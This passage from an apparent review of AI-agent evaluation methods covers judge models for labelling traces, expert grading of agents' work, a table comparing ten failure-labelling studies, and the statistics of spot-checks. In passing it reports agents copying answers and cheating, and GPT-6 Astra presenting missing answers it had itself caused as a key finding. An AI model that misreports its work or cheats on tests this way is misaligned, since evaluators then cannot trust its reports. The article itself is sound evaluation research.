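The objection that matters most for failure taxonomies is that evaluators who need a model to read the logs have to evaluate that model too, and having it read very long traces repeatedly may cost more than running extra tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that a judge model needs to read each trace only a few times. This is convincing for behaviour that people can verify, such as copying an answer, but less so for labels that require interpretation, where a judge can be consistently wrong. Their own comparison of how often agents gave in to customers relies on a judge model's labels on 13 tasks, and they report no human check of those labels.

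### Experts grading finished work

Some evaluators have people judge the finished product. METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored agents' work on 18 software tasks both automatically, with tests written by the original programmers, and by hand, with a rubric. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks that take people about an hour, but AI tools had slowed developers down in a separate trial where many of the tasks were about that long. METR suspected that automatic tests overstate how useful agents are on work that requires more than passing a test.

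Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged AI models' work by the standards it sets for its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every finished product if an employee had submitted it.

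Two of the failures Hong and colleagues describe need very different amounts of checking. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit (the maximum amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone can confirm this from the settings and the results. Hong and colleagues also considered a graph by Fable 5.1 too cluttered compared with a simpler one by an Epoch designer. Many readers would agree, but this is a matter of judgment, so a second designer's independent opinion would make the verdict more reliable.

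A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Graders can't be blinded to the outcome, because the grade is the outcome, but knowing which model produced the work, or that a model produced it at all, could similarly bias them. The October summary does not specify who graded the work, whether they knew its source, or whether anyone graded it a second time. Epoch could test how graders affect the results by removing names, mixing in work by its own staff and having two people grade everything independently. Until then, an evaluator can't tell how much of a gap between models comes from the graders.

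### Ten studies compared

The table compares ten studies from 2025 and 2026 that labelled failures or checked evaluations. A dash means the study didn't clearly report a step, though the team may have done it. The agreement figures are kappa values for agreement between people.

| Study | Who labelled | Traces double coded | Agreement before discussion | Outcome blinding | Successes included | Several labels allowed | Interval given | Usefulness tested |
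|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Experts, then a judge model | 21 | 0.88; 0.79 on new systems | – | – | Yes | – | One repair |
| Fei and colleagues (research agents) | Experts | 50 | 0.85, in the fifth round | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Harbor-Index | Two panels, then a judge model | 182 | 0.66 | No | No | Up to three | – | – |
| Compositional Collapse | Judge model and native speakers | 142 | 0.66 | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
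| OncoRounds | Judge model; one author checked a sample | None reported | None reported | No | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Pitre and colleagues (debates) | Judge model; people checked failures | – | – | In part | Yes | Yes | – | In part |
| Li and colleagues (workflows) | Two annotators | 230 | 0.65 and 0.72 | No | No | One of each kind | – | In part |
| AISI (hacking tasks) | Researchers, text searches and a judge model | None reported | None reported | In part | In part | Yes | – | – |
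| Dubois and colleagues (refusal example) | One researcher and a judge model | None | None | – | – | No | – | – |
| Kirgis and colleagues (airline tasks) | Researchers and judge models; a second team separately | 50 tasks | 0.64 | Unclear | No | No | – | – |

"In part" covers several situations. Pitre and colleagues hid the outcome from the judge for only some of the debates. They compared error rates in successes and failures but did not test a repair. AISI's researchers chose failed transcripts to read, while its judge saw single messages from both solved and unsolved tasks, without a score. Li and colleagues tried their categories on later failures and compared a few labels with the fixes developers had made.

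Outcome blinding is the clearest gap, since the table shows no study in which everyone who assigned labels did so without knowing the result. Few studies labelled successful attempts either. Three did so at least in part, but none of them has a figure for agreement between people. The six studies with such a figure either left successes out or don't clearly report including them. Showing which errors separate failures from successes requires labelling both kinds of attempt and measuring how reliably people apply the labels, and no study in the table clearly does both.

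The two highest kappas, 0.88 and 0.85, come from small samples that the experts labelled while they were still revising the categories together. The three studies with more than 100 double-coded cases have kappas between 0.65 and 0.72. This is a reason not to expect 0.85 from a new team with a written manual, although the studies use different categories, so the comparison doesn't prove that larger samples lower agreement. Only the Compositional Collapse study reports an interval for its kappa. The table has the least evidence on usefulness, with only one direct test of a repair.

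### When a lighter method is enough

Evaluators have good reasons to do less than the table's columns describe. Running one scanner over 90 long failed transcripts cost AISI about £30, or 33 pence each. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100. The researchers who coded failures in automated issue solving needed about four person-hours per case. At that rate, 200 traces would take about 800 hours, and an evaluator who has to report on a model before its release may not have that much time.

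Evaluators also often want to find a fault rather than estimate how common it is. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* distinguishes between flagging problems that need immediate action and collecting data for research. If a scanner reports that an agent tried to use a program that wasn't installed, an engineer can open the log, confirm it and install the program without calculating an agreement statistic such as kappa. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about rare, dangerous actions, for which a few confirmed incidents may be enough evidence.

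A light method can also support a rough rate if the effect is large and no plausible error would change the decision. If a quarter of the refusals counted for B4 were misclassified, more than a fifth of its attempts would still be unusable, and AISI would still have to warn readers about its score.

The same method is too weak for a close comparison between models. If a judge labels 30% of one model's attempts as giving up and 20% of another's, the gap could come from differences in how the models write, so the evaluator needs human labels for both models. Spot-checking the judge's positives won't reveal whether it does. If a person checks 20 random positives and all are right, up to 14% of the positives could still be wrong (at 95% confidence), and the check doesn't cover the cases the judge missed.

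Light methods and full coding also work well in sequence. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with problems in the test environment first, because they distort any measurement of the agent. An evaluator can use light scans to find broken tools, faulty tasks and refusals, fix what can be fixed, and run the tests again. Experts can then spend their time on attempts in which the agent had a fair chance of succeeding.

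Claims that something did not happen need the most checking. Suppose a scanner finds no cheating in 6,390 transcripts, and a person who reads 100 of them at random also finds none. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 190 transcripts. An evaluator who reports that agents did not cheat should therefore state how many unflagged transcripts people read.
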